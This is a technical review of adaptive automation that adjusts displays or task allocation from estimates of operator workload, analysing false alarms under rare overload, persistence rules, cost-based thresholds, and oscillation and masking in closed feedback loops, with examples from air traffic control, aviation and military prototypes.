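# Automation that adapts to operator workload: misread strain, lost situation awareness and over-trust

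## How a machine estimates strain and adapts to it

Adaptive automation changes how automated a task is, or what share of the tasks the machine handles, while the work goes on. Some adaptive systems base these changes on an estimate of the operator's strain, which they compute from brain activity, heart rate, eye movements, behaviour or task demands. Engineers have built such systems for pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers and soldiers, mostly as research prototypes. The aim is to help operators when they need it and to withhold help when it would only leave them idle.

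In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) connected a radar display to an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They tried it with twelve student controllers at the École Nationale de l'Aviation Civile, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. While the workload estimate from the EEG stays low, the screen shows all traffic. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the screen hides aircraft that are neither in the controller's sector nor going to cross it, shows only critical alarms, and highlights whichever aircraft is calling on the radio.

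The estimate can be wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the system classifies a controller who is coping well as overloaded, and the controller loses part of the traffic picture unnecessarily. In a miss, the controller is overloaded but the estimate stays below the threshold, so the screen keeps showing every aircraft. The two errors cause different harm, which depends on what the system changes.

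### Workload, strain and situation awareness

Workload is the demand of the tasks relative to the operator's capacity to meet it. Researchers agree on little beyond that. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) collected 68 definitions in *Human Mental Workload* and found none that the whole field accepts. Strain is the operator's response to workload, seen in body, behaviour or self-report. The international standard ISO 10075-1 makes a similar distinction, using "mental stress" for everything that presses on a person from outside and "mental strain" for its immediate effect on that person, as Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026) explain in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*. The same stress can produce different strain in different operators.

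The machine's body sensors pick up strain, but its designers usually want to know about workload. Workload has to be inferred from strain, and the inference can be wrong because strain has other causes, such as a bad night's sleep or strong coffee.

Performance suffers when workload is too high (overload) or too low (underload), and one job can involve both. Rey-Becerra and colleagues interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy company, who described losing attention during quiet stretches of passive monitoring, then having to handle several tasks and a lot of information at once during sudden network failures.

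Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) illustrates its loss with an Eastern Air Lines crash in Florida, in which all three crew members were busy with a broken light bulb and did not notice that the aircraft was losing height. The crew need not have been overloaded for this to happen, so even a perfect workload estimate might have stayed in the normal range throughout the descent.

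Adaptable automation, unlike adaptive automation, leaves the change to the operator, who might press a button to hand over a task. Usage varies a little, and in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues count a system as adaptive if either the user or the machine can start a change. A handoff is any transfer of a task between the operator and the machine, which the system can force or the operator can agree to. Hinss and colleagues prefer adaptive designs, arguing that adaptable ones assume people can judge their own mental state accurately. That is a fair worry, but the machine's estimate has errors too, so settling the question requires comparing the two error rates.

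### From electrode to display

The Toulouse system shows every link in the chain from sensor to adaptation.

1. Nine electrodes over the front and the parietal region (upper back) of the head record voltage 256 times a second.
2. Software keeps the frequencies between 1 and 30 hertz, subtracts the trace of eye blinks and cuts the signal into two-second windows, with a new window every eighth of a second. It discards any window in which the voltage swings too far or too abruptly to have come from the brain.
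3. From each remaining window it computes the features: the power in the theta band (roughly 4 to 8 hertz) at the front of the head and in the alpha band (roughly 8 to 12 hertz) at the parietal sites. As tasks get harder, theta power tends to rise and alpha power to fall.
4. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant, so that the score is y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b. The weights come from two three-minute calibration runs by the same person, one easy and one hard.
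5. A moving average over 30 seconds smooths the score. The result is the workload estimate.
6. The software compares the estimate with a threshold that it has fitted to that person's calibration data.
7. Above the threshold the display adapts, and below it the display goes back to normal.

The last step makes the arrangement a closed loop: the changed display alters the controller's state, and so the next estimate.

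Some systems don't need a trained classifier. Bailey and colleagues used an engagement index that NASA researchers developed, 20 × beta/(alpha + theta), where beta is a faster band of brain activity than alpha or theta. They computed it over a sliding 20-second window and updated it every two seconds. Other designs use regression, which gives a number on a continuous scale rather than a class.

Calibration trains the classifier to separate two recordings that differ in more than workload. In heavier traffic, the controller has to give more clearances and so talks and moves their hands more, which contaminates the EEG. Aricò and colleagues limited this problem by screening for such artefacts and using only the theta and alpha bands. But discarding contaminated windows may leave less data just when the controller is busiest.

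Smoothing the score over a longer period makes the display switch less often but delays its response. If the raw score jumps from its easy level to its hard level, and the threshold lies halfway between them, a 30-second average takes 15 seconds to reach the threshold. In that time, an airliner at 450 knots flies almost two nautical miles. Aricò and colleagues worked with controllers and human factors specialists to choose 30 seconds as a compromise between stability and a fast response.

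Choosing the threshold also means judging how serious each kind of error is. The Toulouse method looks for the point with the fewest false alarms and the most detections, and gives the two rates equal weight. That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't account for the harm either error would do in a working radar room. A single threshold can also make a display flicker when the estimate hovers around it. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976) reviewed queueing results showing that when switching a server on and off carries a penalty, the best policy uses two thresholds. The server starts helping when more than M customers are waiting, and stops only when the number has fallen to a lower level, m. A similar gap between the thresholds for starting and stopping help would steady a display triggered by workload.

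### What the sensors pick up

Each measure responds to strain and to a good deal else.

| Measure | What it records, and its usual change under load | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp; frontal theta rises, parietal alpha falls | Blinks, speech, movement, fatigue |
| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Blood oxygen in the outer brain, usually behind the forehead; rises with effort, up to a point | Blood flow in the scalp, head movement, fatigue |
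| Heart-rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats; tends to fall | Breathing, posture, exercise, fatigue |
| Pupil size | Tends to grow with mental effort | Light, above all; emotion, drugs |
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest and for how long, jumps between points, blinks | Screen layout, the task itself, fatigue |
| Task performance | Errors and response times; worsens in overload | Skill, strategy, motivation |

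Fatigue can make workload signals conflict. In the studies that Hinss and colleagues reviewed, long hours on a task raised both theta and alpha power, lowered heart rate and raised heart-rate variability. The change in theta is towards heavy load, while the changes in alpha and heart-rate variability are towards light load. A tired controller in heavy traffic may therefore look overloaded on one signal and comfortable on another. Time of day, stimulants and physical activity also shift general arousal.

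A low reading of prefrontal activity can come from a person who has nothing to do or from one who has given up. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with the n-back task, in which people compare each new item with the one shown n steps earlier. When n was seven, the task exceeded what people could do, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex dropped, and they withdrew effort.

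Dehais and colleagues recommend combining several sensors with information about the task and the time of day. This helps, but different measures of workload often disagree, and someone still has to decide which to trust. Designers also can't safely assume that calibration in a simulator carries over to real tasks, since Longo and colleagues point to clear differences between people's physiological responses in the two settings.

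### What sets off a change

A trigger is the rule that turns an estimate or an event into a change in the system. Designers can choose from three broad families of triggers and can combine them.

Event triggers respond to something in the task or the environment. Airbus aircraft, for instance, suppress non-critical alarms during take-off and landing. Such a rule is predictable and crews can learn it in training, but it takes no account of the person, so a novice and a veteran get the same help at the same moment.

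Performance triggers fire when the operator's work gets slower or less accurate. They respond to the individual, but they are only as good as the ability to measure performance, as Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2007) note in *Iterative Experimental Design to Mature Cognitive State Classification Techniques*. A supervisor watching a quiet screen may think hard for minutes while doing almost nothing measurable. People can also maintain their performance by working harder until they no longer can, so the trigger fires late.

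Much of the research has focused on physiological triggers because they provide a continuous signal and need no visible response from the operator. They are also subject to every confound in the table.

### What a wrong trigger does

The adaptations also fall into three families: the system takes a task over, hands one back, or filters and reformats information.

When automation takes over a task on a false alarm, it removes work that the operator was managing. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, warn that too much relief lets operators drift into underload, boredom and lapses of vigilance. The operator may also lose track of the task and have to catch up when it returns. If the system fails to detect real overload, the operator is as overloaded as they would have been without it, unless they over-trust it, meaning they rely on it more than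 its reliability warrants. A miss can then be worse than having no system, because the operator may have stopped managing their own load after always getting help before.

Handing work back to operators makes sense when they have too little to do. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tied the level of automation to controllers' vigilance, which they estimated from EEG and eye tracking. The dangerous mistake is to classify overload as underload, because the system then adds a task when the operator already has too many. The n-back result suggests that a system could make this mistake if it treats low prefrontal activity as spare capacity, and so gives more work to someone who has just stopped coping. Failing to detect real underload does harm more slowly, because it leaves the operator bored, which may not matter until something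 breaks.

The harm from filtering depends on what disappears and for how long. Hinss and colleagues describe a car phone that diverted calls to voicemail when the driver's workload was too high, where a false alarm delays a call. Dehais and colleagues report that blanking an item for about 200 milliseconds can break a person's fixation on it, and an error that short does almost no harm. Removing aircraft from a radar screen is riskier, because a controller can see that a task has changed hands but will find it hard to notice a missing aircraft. Dylan Schmorrow, who managed a US military programme on such displays, told *Avionics* (2005) that a decluttered map would not stay decluttered, because the clutter holds information the user needs for situation awareness. Reformatting, such as highlighting the aircraft that is calling, hides nothing, so at worst it distracts the controller.

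Dehais and colleagues propose an order of escalation that fits these differences. The system would first show operators their own estimated state, then suggest that they delegate a task, then change the interface, and take control only if they still had not responded. Because the mildest steps come first, most false alarms would do little harm. But going through the steps takes time, and a real emergency may not allow enough of it.

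### From queueing theory to the cockpit

The idea of adapting automation to the operator predates the sensors. In the 1970s William Rouse's group at the University of Illinois, with NASA funding, treated the pilot and computer as two servers sharing one queue of tasks, and asked when to switch the computer, "a copilot of sorts", on and off. Rouse later named the concept adaptive aiding. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* reports that his 1988 definition limited aid to moments when human performance needs support to meet the job's requirements. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center addressed the opposite problem, too little work. In *Physiological Assessment of Task Underload*, Comstock, Harris and Pope wanted to detect boredom and complacency and then intervene. In *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, Pope, Bogart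 and Bartolome (1995) let EEG signals switch a set of tasks between manual and automated modes. They compared several indices by how the loop behaved, expecting a good index to make it stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback. The ratio beta/(alpha + theta) did best.

In 2001 the US defence research agency DARPA began funding work that became its Augmented Cognition programme. AFCEA, the armed forces communications association, describes the programme as having four phases. For the second, teams led by Honeywell, DaimlerChrysler, Lockheed Martin and Boeing built closed-loop prototypes for foot soldiers, armoured vehicle drivers, missile coordinators and drone operators. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006) reports that all four met the sponsor's targets, with performance gains of up to 642 per cent. For a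 gain that large, the unaided score must have been less than a seventh of the aided one, so the baseline must have been very poor. Current aviation research puts more weight on how control passes between the operator and the automation. Vogl and colleagues had 24 US Army aviators work with an adaptive system driven by a model of workload. They compared forced with voluntary handoffs, and displays that explained the automation's actions with displays that did not. In driving, researchers have tried milder interventions alongside automation, such as a force-feedback steering wheel that primes the driver's hands for the right movement but leaves the steering to the driver.

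## What error rates imply when overload is rare

If overload is rare, an estimator can classify 80 per cent of its readings correctly and most of its alarms will still be false. Two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of overloaded periods in which the estimator raises an alarm; the rest are misses. Specificity is the share of all other periods in which it raises no alarm; the rest are false alarms.

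Lowering the threshold catches more overload but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Engineers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and call the result a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so improving both rates at once takes better sensors or a better classifier.

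### How many alarms are real

A controller whose display has just changed needs a number that neither rate gives: the chance that the reported overload is real. Bayes' rule supplies it. If p is the share of the time that the operator is overloaded, then

chance that an alarm is real = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

The top line counts the correct alarms and the bottom line counts all alarms. Suppose an eight-hour shift consists of 960 windows of 30 seconds, 5 per cent of them overloaded, and sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80. (That is slightly better than the 75 per cent accuracy that Aricò and colleagues measured on their calibration runs.)

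| | Overload | No overload | All windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 38 | 182 | 220 |
| No alarm | 10 | 730 | 740 |
| All windows | 48 | 912 | 960 |

Only 38 of the 220 alarms, about 17 per cent, are real. On average, a false alarm occurs about every two and a half minutes. The absence of an alarm is far more reliable, since the operator is overloaded in only 10 of the 740 windows without one.

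Before an alarm, the odds of overload are 1 to 19. An alarm multiplies those odds by sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.80/0.20 = 4, which raises them to 4 to 19. For half of all alarms to be real, the multiplier would have to be 19. At the same sensitivity, that requires a false-alarm rate of 0.80/19, or about 4 per cent, which means a specificity of about 96 per cent. Improving sensitivity would help much less, since even with perfect sensitivity only 21 per cent of alarms would be real if specificity stayed at 0.80.

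Test results overstate how often alarms will be correct on the job when the test data contain much more overload than the job does. The Toulouse calibration data were half easy traffic and half hard, and with that mixture 80 per cent of the example estimator's alarms would be correct. In medicine, *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (2024) reports that 82 per cent of a hospital system's warnings were correct, with a sensitivity of 93 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. Those three figures are consistent only if about half the patients had sepsis. If 5 per cent had it, about 20 per cent of the warnings would be correct. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that car collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm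 rate.

Overload may also be much rarer than 5 per cent. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) describes a trial in which people did ten-minute tasks with a mouse, and their estimated workload did not come near the overload threshold in any condition. If operators in a job are never overloaded, every overload alarm will be false, however good the estimator is.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

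One way to reduce false alarms is to change the display only after several consecutive windows exceed the threshold. If errors in different windows were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

False alarms are not independent. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, list slow influences on EEG that neighbouring samples share: electrodes shift, nervous participants relax, drowsiness grows, and tired eyes make people squint, which adds muscle activity to the signal. Any of these can last for many windows, so one false alarm makes another more likely.

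The correlated rows in the table assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors. A false alarm then follows a false alarm 60 per cent of the time instead of 20, and a detection follows a detection 90 per cent of the time instead of 80. All rows assume that the operator's state stays the same throughout the run.

| Alarms needed in a row | Errors | Overload detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
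|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Either | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Two | Independent | 64% | 4% | 46% |
| Two | Correlated | 72% | 12% | 24% |
| Three | Independent | 51% | 0.8% | 77% |
| Three | Correlated | 65% | 7.2% | 32% |

Correlation removes most of the gain, but it also makes false alarms cluster, so the 182 false windows in the shift would form about 73 episodes instead of about 146 shorter ones.

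Hospital data show the same shortfall. *In-Hospital Stroke Risk-State Classification from PPG-Derived Hemodynamic Features* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applied a stroke-risk classifier to pulse recordings from older patients who had no stroke diagnosis. In the worst of six settings, 29 per cent of windows were false positives. The recordings averaged about 13 windows each, so if errors were independent, only 1 or 2 per cent of recordings should have contained five false positives in a row, but 17 per cent did. Some patients probably have a pulse that the classifier labels as dangerous, and waiting for more windows would not correct that. An operator whose normal EEG resembles other people's EEG during overload would pose the same problem.

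Counting alarms is even less useful when the windows overlap. The Toulouse estimate is averaged over 30 seconds, so two successive values can share more than 99 per cent of their data, in which case three high values in a row are hardly more informative than one.

Persistence rules can still help. When SepsisAI required several warnings within a set period, specificity rose from 80 to 97 per cent while sensitivity fell from 93 to 88. But these rules also delay help. In the worked example, waiting for three windows brings help a minute later than acting on the first, and an overload that lasts less than 90 seconds may be over before the count is complete. The added delay can also be longer than the required persistence time. *Federated Flight Anomaly Detection with Self-Supervised Forecasting* (2026) tested a detector of abnormal flight data in which an alarm had to persist for 0.3 seconds.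 False alarms fell from 202 to 27 an hour and detection fell only from 87.8 to 86.1 per cent, but the median delay grew by 1.3 seconds, presumably because the count restarts whenever the score dips.

Designers can limit the harm by delaying only the less urgent alarms. In a neonatal intensive care unit in Rotterdam, Kalden, Goos and colleagues (*The Physiological Effects of an Adjusted Alarm Architecture*, 2025) filtered out some alarms and delayed others by up to three minutes before sending them to nurses' handheld devices. Nearly all the most urgent alarms went through at once. The devices received 84 per cent fewer alarms than the monitors produced, and the number of critical events did not change significantly. However, nurses on the open ward could still hear and see the original alarms, which weakens this as evidence of safety.

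The wait can also depend on how clear the signal is. A driver-fatigue detector in *Confidence-driven adaptive time window for real-time driver fatigue detection* (2026) used about 9 seconds of data when its confidence was high and about 19 seconds when it was low. Its false-alarm rate was 8.3 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for a fixed 15-second window. Part of that improvement came from extra computation, since a fixed window with the same computation had a rate of 11.5 per cent.

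### Setting the threshold by what errors cost

Whether 182 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each one does. The system should help when the chance of overload, multiplied by the harm of leaving an overloaded operator without help, exceeds the chance of no overload multiplied by the harm of unneeded help. If a miss does five times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should act once the chance of overload passes one in six.

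The next table applies this to the same shift, assuming that the estimator's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for normal windows and one for overloaded ones. Changing the threshold therefore changes both error rates. The harm from errors is given in units of one false alarm.

| Threshold | Correct alarms | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 5 | Cost if a miss counts 20 | Cost if a miss counts 50 |
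|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 5 | 314 | 339 | 414 | 564 |
| Middle | 38 | 10 | 182 | 232 | 382 | 682 |
| High | 16 | 32 | 16 | 176 | 656 | 1,616 |
| No system | 0 | 48 | 0 | 240 | 960 | 2,400 |

Each of the three thresholds is the best choice at one of these weightings. If a miss counts 5, the operator would be better off with no system than with the low threshold. With the high threshold, half of the alarms are real, but the system misses two-thirds of the overload. Making half of the alarms real without losing sensitivity would require a better estimator.

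The Toulouse method gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. When 5 per cent of windows are overloaded, there are 19 normal windows for every overloaded one, so equal weighting treats a miss as roughly 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be right for highlighting the aircraft that is calling, but it is hard to defend for hiding aircraft. Yet in the Toulouse system one threshold controls both, along with the filtering of alerts and a more conspicuous collision warning. Separate thresholds would let the system make harmless changes early and hide aircraft only when the evidence of overload is strong.

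Handing a task back needs a separate calculation because the dangerous error here is a miss. Suppose the chance that the operator is overloaded is one half when the automation takes a task. One quiet window divides the odds of overload by four, which leaves a one in five chance that the task goes back to someone who is still overloaded. A second quiet window lowers that chance to one in 17 if the errors are independent, but by less if they are correlated. This is another reason for a gap between the thresholds for starting and stopping help.

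A person has to supply the cost ratio, because it can't come from the sensor data. Gruenwald, Middendorf and colleagues (2017) collected related judgements in a US Air Force study, *Using Pair-Wise Rankings in the Assessment of Adaptive Aiding*. They asked 18 people who had taken part in drone simulations to compare situations by workload, not by how harmful an error would be. In one task, the participants had searched a marketplace through a drone's camera for a person with a sniper rifle and then tracked that person. In the other, they had followed one or two targets on motorcycles. Both tasks included mental arithmetic questions over a headset.

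For each task, the researchers defined 16 situations, each combining what the person was doing with how the task was set up. Participants compared all 120 pairs of situations and chose the one with the higher workload in each pair. In the marketplace, the situation ranked highest was searching through a degraded picture, among 48 other people, while answering a question. Participants chose it in an average of 14.9 of its 15 comparisons. They chose tracking a target already found, with a clear picture, few people and no question, in an average of 0.1.

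Gruenwald and colleagues wanted to use the ranking to check the timing of help. If an estimator triggers help mostly in highly ranked situations, it is probably responding to workload, and researchers can check this in the field, where they can't run control groups. But the ranking doesn't show where overload begins, and people differ in how much they can handle. It also doesn't show how bad each kind of error is. Designers could adapt the method by asking controllers which is worse, losing an aircraft from the screen while coping well or getting no help while overloaded. To set a threshold, they would also need to know how much worse, so they would have to ask how many unneeded changes a controller would accept to avoid one miss.

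### Estimates that can be a range or "unknown"

The estimator can output a set of possible states for each window instead of having to choose between overload and no overload. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2026) does this for a heart-rhythm detector with conformal prediction. This method compares a new reading with labelled calibration data and keeps every label for which the reading is not too unusual. The output can contain one label, both or neither. For workload, both labels would mean that the signal is ambiguous, and neither would mean that it resembles nothing in the calibration data.

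Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, say 95 per cent. That rate is an average over all windows, so when overload is rare, a system that always outputs "no overload" meets it while missing every overload. Calibrating each state separately fixes this but requires enough recorded examples of overload. The guarantee also depends on new data resembling the calibration data. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) found that standard versions fell short of the promised rate on EEG from new patients, and that calibrating on similar cases improved the rate by up to 20 per cent.

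Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, avoid probabilities altogether. They describe a driver by trust in the automation, perceived risk and workload, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume only that unmodelled influences stay within fixed bounds. Each second, the software works through these steps:

1. It takes every state that was possible a second ago and computes where the driver's individual model could lead from there, allowing for the largest disturbance within the bounds.
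2. It removes the states that don't fit the driver's recent choices to use the automation or drive manually.
3. When the driver reports their state, which happens only at certain stops, it removes the states that don't fit the report.
4. If no state remains, it treats the model as wrong, switches to a wider set and refits the model at the next report.

The last step is the most useful for adaptive automation, because an ordinary classifier would keep producing a number from a model that no longer fits. Jeevanandam and Jain tested the method on recordings from a simulator study with 20 drivers, five of whom they excluded. For 11 drivers, the estimated set overlapped with at least three-quarters of the self-reports. The sets covered from 0.4 to 38 per cent of the possible states, and a set as wide as 38 per cent can easily include the reported state but is hard to act on. The software also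 drops any state that doesn't help to predict whether a driver uses the automation, so it doesn't estimate workload for some drivers. Nobody has yet used the method to control a system.

When workload is estimated as a range, the system helps if the whole range lies above the threshold and does nothing if it all lies below. If the range straddles the threshold, the operator's state is unknown and shouldn't be treated as normal, because the EEG tends to be worst when the controller is busiest. A sensible default in that case is to keep the display and the division of tasks as they are, and to show the operator that the estimate is unavailable. Changes that do little harm when wrong, such as highlighting, can go ahead. Rules based on events in the task can also keep running, because they don't need the estimate. Asking operators how they feel would resolve the doubt, but it would give them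 another task at what may be the worst moment.

A system can look better than it is if it can abstain from classifying. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver monitor that uses video, heart rate and skin conductance. It either classifies demand as low or high, or abstains and triggers a cautious intervention. The researchers set separate penalties for misses, other errors, abstentions and delay, and chose the rule with the lowest total on held-out data. Misses fell from 17.4 to 5.3 per cent of high-demand windows, whereas abstaining equally often at random would have left 14.7 per cent as misses. But the monitor abstained on another 12.7 per cent of high-demand windows, so the share it failed to identify stayed at about 18 per cent. The benefit therefore depends on whether the cautious intervention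 helps the driver.

About 89 per cent of the test windows were high-demand, unlike in a job where overload is rare. In one comparison that Qiu and colleagues report, the version that could abstain misclassified 131 of 466 low-demand windows as high-demand, against 3 for the version that always gave an answer. Because there were so few low-demand windows, the extra errors affected little of the test. If the same error rates held on a shift with 5 per cent overload, about 87 per cent of the alarms from the version that always answered would be real, compared with about 14 per cent from the version that could abstain. The 87 per cent figure is based on only three errors.

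## How the feedback loop can mislead the system

Sensitivity and specificity describe an estimator that only monitors the operator. In a closed loop, the system also changes the workload it measures, so even an accurate estimate can lead to bad decisions. The system can keep switching help on and off while demand stays constant. Because help lowers the operator's measured workload, the system can also hand back a task that is still too hard to do without help.

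### Feedback and delay

Feedback is negative when a system's response opposes the change that triggered it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room, and positive when the response amplifies the change. Designers of systems that help overloaded operators want negative feedback, in which a rise in estimated workload prompts the system to give help that lowers the operator's workload.

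Under negative feedback in NASA's experiments with the EEG engagement index, people did a tracking task by hand when their engagement was low, and the computer took over when it was high. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, found that tracking improved and reported workload fell under negative feedback. But Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2000) counted more mode changes under negative feedback than under positive feedback. This makes sense because negative feedback keeps pulling the index back across the switching point, while positive feedback drives it away.

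Delay makes the switching worse. Suppose a job's constant demands give the operator a workload of 80 without help and 50 with it. The workload estimate lags behind the true value with a time constant of 30 seconds, so it closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap every 30 seconds. Help starts when the estimate rises to 65 and stops when it falls to 55, a use of separate on and off thresholds that engineers call hysteresis.

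The estimate t seconds after help starts is 50 + 15e^(−t/30). It reaches 55 when e^(−t/30) = 1/3, which takes 30 ln 3, or about 33 seconds. Help then stops, and t seconds later the estimate is 80 − 25e^(−t/30), which reaches 65 after 30 ln(5/3), or about 15 seconds. Each 48-second cycle contains two mode changes, so the system changes mode roughly 150 times an hour even though demand is constant.

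The estimate stays between 55 and 65 throughout, so in a log of it, workload would appear to be under control. The operator's actual workload jumps between 50 and 80 and is never in the estimate's range. More smoothing slows the cycle but doesn't end it. With a time constant of 60 seconds, the mode still changes about 75 times an hour.

### How far apart the thresholds must be

Let D be the workload without help and R the relief that the help gives, so that the workload with help is D − R. Help can keep restarting only if D is above the start threshold, and it can keep stopping only if D − R is below the stop threshold. Cycling therefore requires

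start threshold < D < stop threshold + R.

No steady demand D causes cycling if the start threshold exceeds the stop threshold by at least the relief R. In the table, the start threshold is fixed at 65 and the relief at 30, while the stop threshold varies.

| Help stops at | Time with help, at D = 80 | Time without | Mode changes an hour | Steady workloads that cause cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
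| 60 | 12 s | 9 s | 346 | 65 to 90 |
| 55 | 33 s | 15 s | 149 | 65 to 85 |
| 51 | 81 s | 20 s | 71 | 65 to 81 |
| 45 | Stays on | – | 0 | 65 to 75 |
| 35 | Stays on | – | 0 | None |

With a relief of 30, an estimate of 35 during help corresponds to a workload of 65 without it. The stop threshold in the last row therefore ends help only when the operator could manage alone. However, it also prolongs help started by a false alarm. If the operator's workload is really 60, help lasts 58 seconds with a stop threshold of 35, compared with 10 seconds at 55. Real estimates also fluctuate, so the gap between the start and stop thresholds needs to be somewhat larger than the relief.

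Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020) warn in *SAHRTA* that an adaptive system that corrects too often will oscillate, and that the operator then has to keep checking the state of every task. Deciding only once every five minutes would avoid this but could leave someone overloaded for that long. They treat their own system as a controller. Participants walked between four screens, each showing one task from a simulated aircraft, while the software estimated their workload every five seconds from the last 30 seconds of heart, breathing, posture and voice data. After three overload estimates in a row, or when it predicted a performance score below 0.70, the software automated the tasks the participant was not working on. It returned them after three underload estimates, or when the predicted score rose above 0.85.

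Under the threshold rule, their performance trigger may still cycle. In the overload condition, the average score was 0.56 without adaptation and 0.77 when the system automated tasks. If the relief from automation is that difference of 0.21, it exceeds the gap of 0.15, and the automation would cycle on and off for anyone with a steady unaided score between 0.64 and 0.70. This calculation is rough because the study had only 18 participants, different people worked with and without adaptation, and the score covered only the active tasks. Heard and colleagues also attribute some of the larger tracking errors to the delay before the system detected the overload.

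Rapid switching between manual and automatic control may itself cause harm. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley gave pilots a tracking task that switched between the two every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, while they also managed fuel and monitored systems. The length of the cycle significantly affected their tracking. These switches followed a fixed schedule, and switches triggered by a workload estimate would be harder to anticipate.

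### When help hides the demand

Help that works lowers the operator's strain, and the system can mistake this for a fall in demand, which is known as the masking problem. In the first example, an estimate of 55 looks comfortable only because the help is on. When the help stops, workload goes back to 80.

A wide gap between thresholds solves this only if the relief stays the same. When automation takes over a whole task, the relief equals that task's current demand, which can grow while the operator is not doing it. Suppose the operator's other tasks ease until workload with help is 30, while the automated task's demand grows from 30 to 45. Even with a stop threshold of 35, the system hands the task back and workload jumps to 75. Measurements of the operator's body would not show the increase in demand beforehand, because the operator was not doing that task.

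In 2005, three Honeywell researchers, Mathan, Dorneich and Whitlow, described the problem in *Automation Etiquette in the Augmented Cognition Context*. They were designing a system for soldiers on foot as part of DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme. Its scheduler played urgent radio messages at once and saved the rest on a tablet, and a vibrating belt guided the soldier around likely ambushes. Other programs filled in most of a request for medical evacuation and drew yellow boxes around possible enemies in surveillance photographs.

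Mathan and colleagues identified three dangers. Body signals fluctuate quickly, so help triggered by them could come and go disruptively. Once help begins, those signals no longer show how hard the situation is, so the system may return control when the soldier can't handle it. If the system takes over parts of several tasks, the soldier can be left unsure what the system is doing.

To counter the fluctuation, the researchers combined several signals, including EEG, heartbeat, skin conductance and pupil size. They were also adding a vote over time, in which the system acts on the most frequent classification within a time window.

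Because of masking, the sensors could start the help but not end it. The scheduler stopped after the soldier indicated they had caught up on the saved messages, and the belt kept guiding until the soldier reached the destination. This is sound because neither stopping condition depends on how strained the soldier looks. But it prolongs some false alarms, since a soldier who gets the belt's guidance unnecessarily keeps getting it for the whole route.

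An icon on the soldier's head-up display showed when the scheduler was holding messages back, and the belt's pulses made it obvious that navigation help was on. The evacuation request went out only after the soldier approved it. Training stressed that the yellow boxes were only about 68 per cent accurate and that participants should keep searching for themselves.

Honeywell tested the package with 13 experienced video game players in a simulated city built on the game Quake III. Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues (2005), in *Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System*, give the detailed results. (They list 14 participants, but their statistical tests fit 13.)

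| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages answered or obeyed correctly | 57 of 143 | 114 of 143 |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 22 of 84 | 49 of 84 |
| Ambushes entered, by 12 participants | 19 | 5 |
| Evacuation questions answered correctly | 50 of 98 | 98 of 98 |
| Accuracy in finding targets in photographs | 66% | 85% |

The same people did the first four tasks with and without help, while separate groups did the photograph task. The differences are large, but the experiment compared only help with no help. Participants might have done just as well if the belt and the scheduler had been on all the time or had come on at random. The experiment therefore can't show that measuring strain was useful. It also didn't test the remedy for masking, because no condition used the sensors to determine when to stop helping.

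Honeywell designed the photograph task to wear down attention over 20 minutes with few targets, but people without help were as accurate at the end as at the start. The boxes improved performance, but there was no measured loss of vigilance for them to correct. In the other tasks, participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly with and without help, although most said the tasks were easier with it.

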